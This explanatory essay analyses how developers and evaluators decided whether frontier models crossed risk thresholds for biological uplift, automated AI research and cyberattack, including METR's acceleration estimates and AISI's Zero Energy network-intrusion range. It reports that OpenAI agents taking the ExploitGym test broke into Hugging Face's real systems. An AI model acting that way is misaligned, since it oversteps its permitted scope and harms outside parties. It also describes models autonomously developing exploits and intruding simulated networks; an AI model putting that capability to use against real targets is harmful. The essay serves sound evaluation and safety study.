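Developers still argue that their models fall short on new weapons, but the question sets give that argument little support. In 2025, Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio as a weak indicator. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10%, and Sonnet 3.7 seemed to have beaten that. Anthropic could not say what a passing score would be, and did not count the test as strong evidence that a model fell short.

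Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised Anthropic for relying too much on a single text-based uplift trial when it ruled out this higher threshold for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. The model came extremely close to the cutoff in that trial, and outsiders had no good way to tell how much confidence the trial deserved.

Greenblatt nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but largely for reasons other than the published biology results. The main reason was the assumption that the model was a modest improvement on its predecessors. Greenblatt wanted third parties to review the evaluations and give their own judgement.

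When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it again judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is close to what the threshold described before the May revision, so Mythos 5 may have met the old wording but not the new, although the old wording also set a higher minimum for the harm.

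For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, then relied largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. It reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. This is a reasonable way to classify a similar model, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

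Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, but without Fable's strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that it was also below the higher threshold.

The most informative evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on demanding research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account. One scenario was about viruses that infect bacteria and another was about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants in each. Thirteen participants in the virus scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

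No report from this or any earlier exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although Mythos 5.2 would look like a large advance if judged by time saved. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that it was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered. Such judgement is much of what the rare expert described in the threshold provides.

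The exercise compared people's work with estimates of what they could have done without AI, rather than with the work of a control group. Such estimates can be wrong. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Participants in Anthropic's exercise also reported significant operational problems, some due to the software around the model. If those problems held the teams back, the feasibility scores may understate what the model could do.

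OpenAI found a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) cites a trial in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. It is somewhat reassuring that two developers agree, but the trial used only two experts, and OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts. The finding is therefore better evidence about attackers without specialist knowledge than about the experts in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

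OpenAI also had an outside company test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run by itself, which is relevant to the automated route to Critical. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden jump

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, since the improvement was modest and seemed unlikely to have pushed the model over it. But he asked what higher number would have changed Anthropic's decision. He expects a future model to overcome the weaknesses that hold current ones back, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

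There is good reason to share this doubt. Suppose a project needs four abilities and can be no better than the weakest of them. A model scores 3 out of 10 on judgement and 6 on the other three. If later versions raise those three scores to 9, the project still rates 3. If the next version raises judgement to 8, the project goes from 3 to 8 in a single release. The earlier results would have given evaluators no warning, and they would have come to see rising scores on the other abilities as harmless.

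Anthropic might still detect such a jump when it happened, because its exercise measures feasibility and judgement directly. Detection before release would be enough to put stronger safeguards in place, provided that the participants got the most out of the model and the graders recognised an unusually good plan. But Anthropic would not have time to prepare those safeguards in advance.

Greenblatt and Mowshowitz both accepted Anthropic's risk tier placements partly because each model seemed only a little better than the one before. That is a sensible way to fill gaps in the evidence while progress is gradual, but it would fail for a model that is much better than its predecessor, which is the kind Mowshowitz worries about.

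## Automated AI research: a threshold set at twice the normal pace

A company can study its own research to see whether AI is speeding up AI research, whereas evaluators of biological risk have to infer what strangers might do with a model in unobserved laboratories. Anthropic had training records and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it could ask its own researchers. Measurement still did not settle the question in 2026, because the threshold was a doubling of the pace of progress and several of the main estimates were close to that.

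### The February ruling on Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, its task-based tests had mostly saturated. Outside tests were similarly saturated. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated.

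Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so that interval spans about two years of progress. A test this imprecise can show that a model is good at software, but not whether it is close to a particular level of research ability.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Five at first gave answers that did not rule out the threshold, and Anthropic followed up with them before reaching its conclusion. It also used internal tests of AI research and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but this evidence was not public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

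METR reviewed the argument in May and did not think it supported its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which matters because each person is 6% of the sample.

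Coarse answer options are a particular problem when a survey is used to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. If the lowest option is "below 50%", someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold gives the same answer as someone who thinks the chance is 45%. It would be alarming if sixteen people thought the chance was 45%. Follow-up questions can also bias a survey if the company asks them only of people whose answers were inconvenient, because nobody else gets a chance to change their mind.

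A larger sample would give a better estimate of what Anthropic's staff believe, but colleagues who use the same model on the same projects may all be wrong in the same way.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It cited its own evaluations and the absence of any public reports, since the model's release, of it automating research in a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The placement was right as far as anyone could tell, but some of the best evidence for it became available only after Anthropic made the decision.

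METR also objected that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace it.

### What counts as double

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold as revised in July, its second revision of the year. The first is that a single model can do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price. The second is that the pace at which AI capabilities improve doubles, which addresses the kind of acceleration METR had in mind.

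The policy defines a doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Suppose a normal year's progress is equivalent to scaling up a model ninefold. These gains multiply from year to year, so a company at twice the normal pace would make progress equivalent to an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up in one year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such a contribution. The policy also notes that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

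A doubling counts only if AI could plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of it. If a company made its models improve twice as fast by hiring many more researchers and buying far more computing power, the speed-up would end when the money ran out. But a speed-up caused by better models would produce still better models, which could speed up research again. The threshold is meant to catch this second case, so Anthropic also requires that the trend, if it continued, would likely bring even greater acceleration.

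This threshold specifies the size of the effect, which the biological thresholds leave vague. But a tester has to estimate the ratio of the actual pace of research to the pace without AI assistance, which can no longer be observed, and then decide what caused the change.

### An August estimate just under two

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had publicly said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic kept its assessment of the risk from automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, found noticeably less conviction behind the rating. Anthropic's best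 task-based tests for automated research had also saturated.

METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

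An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold. Nobody involved thought they could measure the pace of AI research that precisely, so "less than two", though true of the estimate, overstated what Anthropic knew.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

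### METR's estimate for October

METR published a second document the same day, on how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not test the unreleased models.

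Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range was a loose judgement based on several kinds of evidence, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls it a confidence interval.

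The main public evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The table shows how much the estimated acceleration depends on how it is calculated, and lists some other figures people quote about the speed of work at Anthropic.

| Figure | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | One leading indicator in the private August report | Brinsa |
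| About 1.7 | Growth of the index relative to its earlier rate, before METR added recent internal models | Mowshowitz |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The same comparison in METR's main analysis | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other reasonable analysis choices | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with all developers' models included | Bot Mutiny |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3 unsurprising) | METR's overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | Bot Mutiny |
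| About 12 | How much faster staff said they did their own work with the best internal model | Brinsa |

### Uncertainty in the data

The main estimate of 1.9 is below the threshold of two, but its interval extends well above it. If the interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the ratio is above two. If the true ratio were 1.9, ruling out two with 95% confidence would mean shrinking the error to about a fifth or a sixth of its current size, which would take roughly 25 to 40 times as much independent benchmark data on each model.

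Even that would not be enough, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. More questions would make each score more precise but would not show which assumption is right.

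Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Either the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first would mean that part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact of the index.

A faster pace is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. If an index normally rises 10 points a year, and a new model adds 10 points at once before progress continues at the old pace, the index will be 20 points higher after a year. A steady doubling of the pace gives the same total. After two years the jump would have produced a gain of 30 points and the doubled pace 40, but a developer that wants an early warning cannot wait that long.

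Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a jump at Claude Mythos followed by ordinary progress. The scores of unreleased models make this harder to argue. METR could also date each model from when most Anthropic employees got access to it, which is closer than the release date to when the company achieved the improvement.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material might justify more confidence than the index does, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even with access to it, METR evidently could not narrow its range to entirely above or entirely below twice the normal pace.

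### Uncertainty in the baseline

Whether progress has doubled depends on which past rate is used, and better data would not settle that choice. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers partly to the fastest extended progress without much help from AI. If the index rose 10 points a year on average in the earlier period but 12 points a year during its best sustained stretch, a current pace of 20 points a year would be double the average but only 1.67 times the best stretch.

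Brinsa reports that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. A slow period lowers a baseline set by the average pace but not one set by the fastest stretch, so the choice of baseline could change the answer.

It is unclear whether progress in late 2025 belongs in the baseline. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up. If so, some of that faster progress might count as progress made without significant AI assistance, which would raise the baseline and lower every later ratio. Whether a few fast months count as "extended" progress depends on how one reads the policy.

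Another problem is that the threshold refers to AI capabilities in general, while METR's conclusion is about tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. Models might be improving at twice the normal pace on those tasks but more slowly at deciding which experiment to run. The index would not show this difference, because benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that someone can grade.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

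METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had simply started to increase its training compute faster. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This was a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher there told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

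If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. Anthropic would therefore have reached a doubling compared with the past pace, but not if the policy's first baseline is read as today's pace minus AI's contribution.

On the second reading, the uncertainty about causes matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's policy requires only that AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. An estimate that AI accounts for 80% of it easily meets this requirement, and 50% probably would too. An error of 30 percentage points in AI's share might therefore not affect whether the company crosses the threshold, but a 10% error in the pace could.

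### Why faster researchers are weak evidence of faster progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Neither figure means that the company has crossed the threshold, because code and working hours are only inputs to progress.

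Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from training models with more computing power and from finding better methods, which get more capability from the same computing power. AI assistance mainly helps with the methods, so they would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace.

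Suppose that in a normal year, training compute grows threefold and methods improve threefold, for a ninefold scale-up. Doubling the pace requires an 81-fold scale-up in a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal improvement in one year. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, and widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

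Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic model where the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power:

discovery rate ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they now do faster. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI must be making researchers about ten times faster, which is close to the 12 times that staff reported.

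The agreement provides only modest support for either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it is sensitive to the assumption that labour has half the weight. If labour had two-thirds, tripling the rate of discovery would take only about a fivefold speed-up. METR regarded the Slack polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

Cotra's argument also shows why it would be hard to tell from productivity surveys whether a company near this threshold has crossed it. Under the same assumptions, with an even split between compute and methods and ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas, researchers would be working about 6.8 times faster at 1.8 times the normal pace, and nine times faster at exactly twice the normal pace. Staff would have to tell a sevenfold speed-up in their own work from a ninefold one, and an answer of "about 12" in a Slack poll is not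 that precise.

### Two ways of saying the threshold was met

Cotra published this analysis on 6 November, the day after METR's assessment. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, because progress was about twice as fast as before and AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Cotra had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence, and presented the analysis as a personal reading of the report and the policy.

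By then, Anthropic had warned investors in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it announced that it had done so. Its reason, quoted by Zinner, was "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

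A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, although Anthropic was uncertain. The two statements are compatible. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, and many models contribute to the pace of the company's research over time. That pace could therefore double, crossing the threshold, without Anthropic judging that any particular model had met it.

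Cotra and Anthropic reached the same conclusion from different evidence. Cotra relied on what had happened over the past year and accepted "about twice" as enough. METR's range extends well above and below two, so the public data don't establish whether Anthropic had crossed a strict threshold of two.

The claim about expected progress is easier to defend. If the pace rose steadily over the year from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate, it would average only 1.9 times the old rate, despite ending well above two. A company that sees acceleration and has reason to think it will continue can therefore expect its pace to pass twice the old rate before its yearly average does. This argument fails if the improvement was a single jump, which is why the unreleased models matter so much.

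Waiting for observed results also means detecting an acceleration late, because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research that produced it is over. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, the company added that this had already happened. METR found that the threshold might plausibly have been crossed by mid-July, but the finding did not become public until nearly four months after that date.

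But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. In its filing, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, so later results can't easily show that the expectation was wrong. Anthropic redacted forecasts of how future models would perform, though METR saw them.

Anthropic's policy for this threshold includes a plan to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Anthropic also plans to assess systematically whether its models behave as intended. In the November filing, it wrote that it was still assessing the data and evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

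## Cyberattack: a boundary that tests did separate

In biology and automated AI research, evaluators had to infer a lot from their results to judge whether a model met the threshold as worded. They had to infer much less for cyberattack. In 2026, tests by three organisations found a large difference between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical. This is the strongest case so far that evaluations can tell neighbouring risk tiers apart, although the evidence is better that Astra belongs above the boundary than that Sol belongs below it.

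### OpenAI's two cyberattack thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning systems with a fair amount of added protection, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this category in February 2026.

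OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach Critical. Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. Or it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

These two tiers are closer to points on a single scale than the biological tiers are. Critical differs from High mostly in requiring better-protected targets, more original attacks and less human direction. Critical is also defined by what the model does by itself, so a tester can run the model against a target without recruiting volunteers.

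### How OpenAI reached the rating

OpenAI's two tests for the High threshold could not help it assess Critical because both had saturated, so OpenAI retired them. Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that this was partly due to memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

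The expert assessments were more informative. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. After another 12 hours, the attack worked on the official release. Developing an attack on the operating system took Astra no more than 12 hours.

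An outside tester, the security company Irregular, was less impressed by Astra's performance against the best-protected systems. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, described large gains over Sol, but neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. OpenAI adds that there were seven of these challenges and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This is the main published evidence against the Critical rating, but it is weak. Seven failures in seven attempts rule out only success rates above about 35%. Irregular also tested the model without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's specialists allowed it. OpenAI's two successes are harder to dismiss, even if two systems are not "many".

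### The UK's test on a simulated network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and work its way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one. Outside security specialists helped build the network and review its design.

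GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a solution took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run.

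Twelve runs are enough to show a high success rate when a model succeeds in all of them, though they would be far too few to separate a 20% rate from a 30% one. A model that solved the range half the time would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is 78%. For GPT-6 Astra it is 76%, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. OpenAI's threshold does not specify how often a model must succeed, but this hardly matters when the rate is so high.

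Chance also poorly explains the difference between the models. If Sol had made only three attempts and were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the probability that all three failures among the 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

### Which parts of the Critical wording the result meets

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI thought the results showed in particular that the models could devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

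The result meets some parts of that wording more directly than others. The models worked from a general goal without human help. The attack was also meaningfully new, because there was no planted route to find. AISI saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

The evidence for "end-to-end" is weaker. AISI set up the range incorrectly and gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already had a foothold, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Astra's success against a browser is some evidence that it could do this too, but no published test combines gaining a foothold with the rest of the attack.

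The term "hardened" is also debatable. Zero Energy had automated security controls and followed many standard defensive practices, but no security team was watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The lack of defenders probably made the test easier, since no one would respond if a model's activity was conspicuous. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks about evading detection.

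The threshold refers to more than one hardened target, but AISI tested only one, Zero Energy, however many times it repeated the test. If each network counts as one observation, one success in one trial gives a 95% lower bound of just 5% on the share of hardened networks that Astra can attack. Concluding that Astra can attack hardened networks in general requires judging that Zero Energy is typical of them. Its reviewed design and lack of a planted weakness are reasons to think it is.

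AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. Disabling them was right for assigning a tier, because OpenAI chooses safeguards after it sets the tier.

Zero Energy is not evidence that a model meets the other condition for Critical, which requires attacks on many real critical systems. OpenAI has its own expert assessments for that condition. But a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions, and two organisations, using different targets, each found strong evidence for a different one.

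### Why this boundary was easier to test

A tester can usually use a program to check whether a cyberattack worked. In some of OpenAI's tests, for example, the model has to retrieve a secret it can reach only by breaking in. Nobody has to grade a plan or estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. On ExploitGym, a test of 869 known flaws, however, a second AI model also has to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. On another test, OpenAI found the public grading program was not accurate enough and improved it.

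The task also resembles the harm. Attacks on simulated and real networks still differ in defenders, scale and luck, but the model does most of the same work in both.

Repeating the test takes little money or time. At the median costs, all 23 completed Astra runs would come to less than $7,000 in model usage. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, whereas the laboratory trial with biology novices took eight weeks. The range itself was the expensive part, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it.

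But the most important reason may be that the models were so far apart. The table compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | None solved | 11 of 11 | AISI |
| Sandbox Bench, unknown flaws in software like OpenAI's own | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench, analysing programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI |
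| FrontierCyber, real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, hardest challenges only | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% | Irregular |

Except on the hardest challenges, Astra is well ahead on every test, no matter who ran it, so a flaw in one test could not explain the pattern. The same methods would separate two models less clearly if their scores were only a few points apart. Zero Energy could separate the two Astra models only by time and cost, not by success rate.

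### Why Sol's failures show less

Sol's failures are weaker evidence for its High rating than Astra's successes are for a Critical rating. AISI accepts that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

AISI had already seen that a failed test may reveal little about a model's abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Its performance across the ranges was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The next month, a newer version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI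 Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Failures are especially hard to interpret in long attacks. The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, has 32 steps. If failing any step meant failing the whole attack, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish only 3% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would finish 72% of the time. Real models can recover from mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but modest differences in reliability can still produce large differences in the final result. A range is therefore very good at distinguishing between models near its level of difficulty, but a model with no successes may be only slightly worse than one that usually succeeds.

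Results from July are consistent with this. On AISI's narrow tasks, which test one skill at a time, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on The Last Ones. It adds that the tests could not show whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. The difference would matter to OpenAI, because better agent software might fix poor planning but would not supply a missing skill.

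An incident in July is a further reason for caution about models below Critical. OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, and it had not rated any other model Critical. It is debatable whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, but the incident makes it harder to treat a failure in a simulated network as proof that a model cannot attack a real one.

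### How quickly the ranges stopped separating models

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten. This is weak evidence of progress, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting through nearly the whole attack, so a developer could no longer learn much about the strongest models from the range. It was never a test of the Critical threshold, because its network was small and weakly defended.

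AISI expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but two models saturated it the first time AISI used it. This matters little for OpenAI's present scheme, which has no tier above Critical, but a developer that wanted to divide Critical in two would need a harder range. AISI's next version will test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold. That should fix the problem with the starting access but will not by itself make the range hard enough.

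Zero Energy may still be useful for placing the weaker models and other developers' models that AISI plans to test, some of which could be much closer to the boundary than Sol and Astra were. If a model solved the range in 4 of 12 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 10% to 65%, and OpenAI would have to decide how often a model must succeed to count as Critical.

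## Rules for deciding when the results do not settle the tier

A developer whose model solves a test in 4 of 12 runs still has to choose the model's safeguards. Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, because the model keeps its current protections in the meantime. The table lists six rules for assigning a tier when the results are unclear, and a developer can combine several of them.

| Rule | What triggers a response | Who bears the burden |
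|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | Evidence that the model has crossed the threshold | Anyone who wants stronger safeguards |
| Proof of safety | Failure to show that the model is below the threshold | The developer, if it wants to keep weaker safeguards |
| Safety margin | A result within a set distance of the threshold | The developer, if it wants to continue as before |
| Early warning level | A result at a lower mark, set in advance | The developer, which must investigate further |
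| Provisional placement | An unclear result when a decision cannot wait | Anyone who later wants to remove the safeguards |
| Outside review | A disputed placement or secret evidence | The developer, which must persuade a reviewer |

### Proving danger and proving safety

Suppose the threshold for the higher tier is a 50% success rate, and a model succeeds in four of 12 runs. A model exactly at the threshold would succeed in four or fewer about 19% of the time, so the result does not settle whether the tested model has crossed it. The tested model stays in the lower tier if the developer requires proof of danger, and moves up if the developer requires proof of safety.

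Requiring proof of danger before placing a model in the higher tier rewards weak testing. Small tests and poor elicitation rarely prove danger, so a careless developer would keep more of its models in the lower tier than a careful developer would.

Requiring proof of safety gives developers a reason to test well, but they may not be able to provide it. If the threshold were a 10% success rate, even 12 failures in a row would not be enough, because they rule out only rates above about 22%. Every model would move up a tier until its developer could run a larger test.

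Anthropic began requiring proof of safety in October 2024. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep a model under baseline protections only if it made a case with four parts. It had to map the most likely and serious threats, provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from the model. It also had to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the test results before the next round. If the case failed, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and then check that the model was far enough below the next one. The company expected that there might be a "substantial period" when it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

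Under version 3.4 of the policy, an unclear capability result no longer automatically moves a model up a tier. Anthropic still thinks developers should make a strong argument for safety, but that argument is now about the risk that remains after safeguards, not about which side of the threshold a model is on.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Both rules leave open how strong the proof must be. One way to decide is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C_over be the cost of protecting a model too heavily, C_under the cost of protecting it too lightly, and p the probability that it has crossed the threshold. Moving the model up has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and leaving it in the lower tier has an expected cost of p × C_under. Moving it up is cheaper when

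p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If under-protecting is nine times worse than over-protecting, the cut-off is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should then treat a model as higher-tier whenever the chance that it has crossed the threshold is above 10%, even if it probably has not.

Suppose the threshold is a true score of 50 on some test, and a model scores 42 with a standard error of 5. Suppose also that the evaluators considered all true scores equally likely before the test (a flat prior). The threshold is 1.6 standard errors above the model's score, so the probability that the true score is above 50 is about 5.5%. This is less than 10%, so the model stays in the lower tier.

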